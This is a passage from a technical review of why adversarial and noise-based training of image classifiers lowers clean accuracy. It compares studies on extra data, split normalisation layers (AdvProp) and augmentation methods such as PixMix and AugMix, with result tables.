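The extra images recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. But standard training also improved with them, and adversarial training remained 4.6 points behind it. A shortage of data therefore seems to explain only part of the drop. The extra images also suited the task unusually well, because they came from the same collection as CIFAR-10.

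Random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. A slightly rotated photograph keeps nearly all its detail, unlike a noisy one, so this result is weak evidence about how noise affects clean accuracy.

### Separate normalisation layers

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that shared normalisation layers cause much of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. Their method, AdvProp, uses two sets of these layers. Clean images pass through the main set and attacked copies through the auxiliary set, while all other layers are shared. The two losses count equally, as with λ = 0.5. After training, the network keeps only the main set.

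The table shows clean ImageNet accuracy in percent, with training attacks of up to 4 grey levels. EfficientNet-B7 is a large and more accurate convolutional network:

| Network | Clean training | Attacks, shared layers | Attacks, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

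For the ResNets, separating the layers turned a drop in clean accuracy into a small gain. Separate layers also improved robustness to common corruptions. EfficientNet-B7's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 59.4 to 56.0 with shared layers and to 52.9 with separate ones.

The results also support limited capacity as a cause. Separate layers improved the smallest EfficientNet by 0.9 points and the largest by 0.1. When Xie and colleagues sent clean images through the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 in the largest. Larger networks seem better at handling both kinds of image with the same layers. But size alone does not prevent the loss, since even ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with shared layers.

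AdvProp takes a lot of compute because it generates an attack for every batch. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), AdvProp's accuracy falls severely when training stops early enough to use the same compute as ordinary training. Random noise would avoid the extra computation for attacks.

For random alterations, however, the evidence for separate normalisation layers is much weaker. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of level 0.2. Clean accuracy was 93.2% with one set of normalisation layers. It was 95.2% when noisy images used the auxiliary layers and the main layers were used for Cutout images, which have a patch blanked out. But Cutout alone gave 94.9%, so the separate layers may have contributed little.

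A further experiment separated the parts. It used RandAugment, which applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes:

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| RandAugment only | 95.8% |
| Cutout images added, shared layers | 96.1% |
| Separate means and variances | 96.1% |
| Separate learned scales and shifts as well | 96.3% |

Using separate means and variances, which should correct for mixed batches, made no difference. When the main layers received completely unaltered images, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with RandAugment alone. Merchant and colleagues attribute this drop partly to overfitting.

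They also report a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that depends on which normalisation layers are used at test time. In the two-feature example, using separate layers amounts to telling the model whether an input is clean, and someone still has to supply that information when the model is used.

### Five alterations compared

If robustness always cost clean accuracy, methods that gained more of one would lose more of the other. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, compared five ways of altering training images. None is plain random noise. PixMix blends other pictures into the image, DeepAugment passes it through an image-processing network, and StyleAug changes its style. The table shows clean accuracy and average error on corrupted images, both in percent:

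| Alteration | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 70.4 | 42.6 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 74.2 | 46.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 74.7 | 35.1 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 49.3 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 38.8 | 70.9 | 54.4 | 75.5 |

Yoo and Yoon describe the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness as weak, without giving a coefficient. The correlation between gains in clean accuracy and gains in accuracy on corrupted images, calculated from their figures for the five methods, is 0.96 on CIFAR-100, 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on ImageNet. The ImageNet value is positive only because StyleAug did badly on both measures. Among the other four methods, greater robustness always came with lower clean accuracy. PixMix and DeepAugment each reduced corruption error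 by about three points for every point of clean accuracy they lost.

Overfitting may explain why the results differ between datasets. The CIFAR-10 network trained without alterations reached only 90.3% clean accuracy, while a smaller WideResNet in the experiments of Merchant and colleagues reached 93.8% with just flips and crops. A network that overfits this much can benefit a lot from varied training images. On ImageNet, Yoo and Yoon trained a ResNet-18, which is small for 1.2 million images and may have had no spare capacity.

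Their explanation is that training works best when some altered images stay close to the originals. This should lead to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.1% for PixMix and none for StyleAug. But PixMix was more robust to corruptions than AugMix, so the number of nearby images does not determine how the methods rank in robustness. Gaussian noise at a fixed level moves nearly every image by about the same distance, roughly 5.5 for a CIFAR image at σ = 0.1. If nearby examples matter, they have to come from the clean part of the mixed loss.

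### When the cost is large, small or negative

The table compares clean accuracy with that of ordinary training in each study. A minus sign means that clean accuracy fell:

| Study | Change in training | Effect on clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yin, Liu and colleagues | White noise at 5 dB, no clean speech | Word error about ten times as high |
| Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues | Gaussian noise on every image | −2.6 (CIFAR-10), −1.9 (ImageNet) |
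| Rusak and colleagues | Gaussian noise on half of each batch, pretrained network | −0.2 |
| Wiemann and colleagues | Gaussian noise in all 100 epochs, or in 10 | −17.7, or +0.8 |
| Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues | Gaussian noise of level 0.1, or strong blur on many images | About 0, or about −20 |
| Gontijo Lopes and colleagues | Gaussian noise in patches | +0.4 (CIFAR-10), −0.4 (ImageNet) |
| Merchant and colleagues | Gaussian noise, one set of normalisation layers | −0.6 |
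| Trinh and colleagues | Random noise on the weights | −0.2 (ResNet-50), +5.0 (ViT) |
| Yoo and Yoon | PixMix | +9.9 (CIFAR-100), −2.6 (ImageNet) |
| Kurakin and colleagues | One-step attacks on all images, or on half | −1.9, or −0.6 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Multi-step attacks on all images, or on half | −12.6, or −7.5 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Multi-step attacks, without or with unlabelled images | −7.9, or −3.4 |
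| Xie and colleagues | Attacks on ResNet-50, shared or separate layers | −3.2, or +0.4 |

The best-supported explanation for the drop in clean accuracy is the amount of clean data used in training. Several studies varied this amount while keeping the network and the perturbation the same, and the drop shrank every time clean examples replaced some of the perturbed ones. Clean speech had the same effect in speech recognition, and Arden's low accuracy on unperturbed inputs is consistent with their small weight in its training.

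The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the strength of the perturbation. In tests by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, only the stronger noise levels reduced clean accuracy. Training on multi-step attacks also reduced it far more than training on one-step attacks, though the two studies in the table used different datasets and networks.

Gains in clean accuracy appear mostly where ordinary training overfits. Trinh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet. With ordinary training, its clean error was 28.6% after 100 passes over the data and 28.7% after 200, so the extra passes did not help. With noise on the weights, the same extra passes lowered the error from 25.5% to 23.8%. When training already included strong image alterations, weight noise lowered clean error only from 20.3% to 20.1%.

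Wiemann and colleagues also propose that their gains come from noisy phases helping training escape poor solutions without forgetting the clean data. Their results do not distinguish this effect from reduced overfitting.

The most favourable results may also be partly due to the choice of settings. Wiemann and colleagues scaled the noisy updates by a factor that was about the best of those they tried, and Gontijo Lopes and colleagues required a minimum clean accuracy. Other settings could reduce clean accuracy considerably more.
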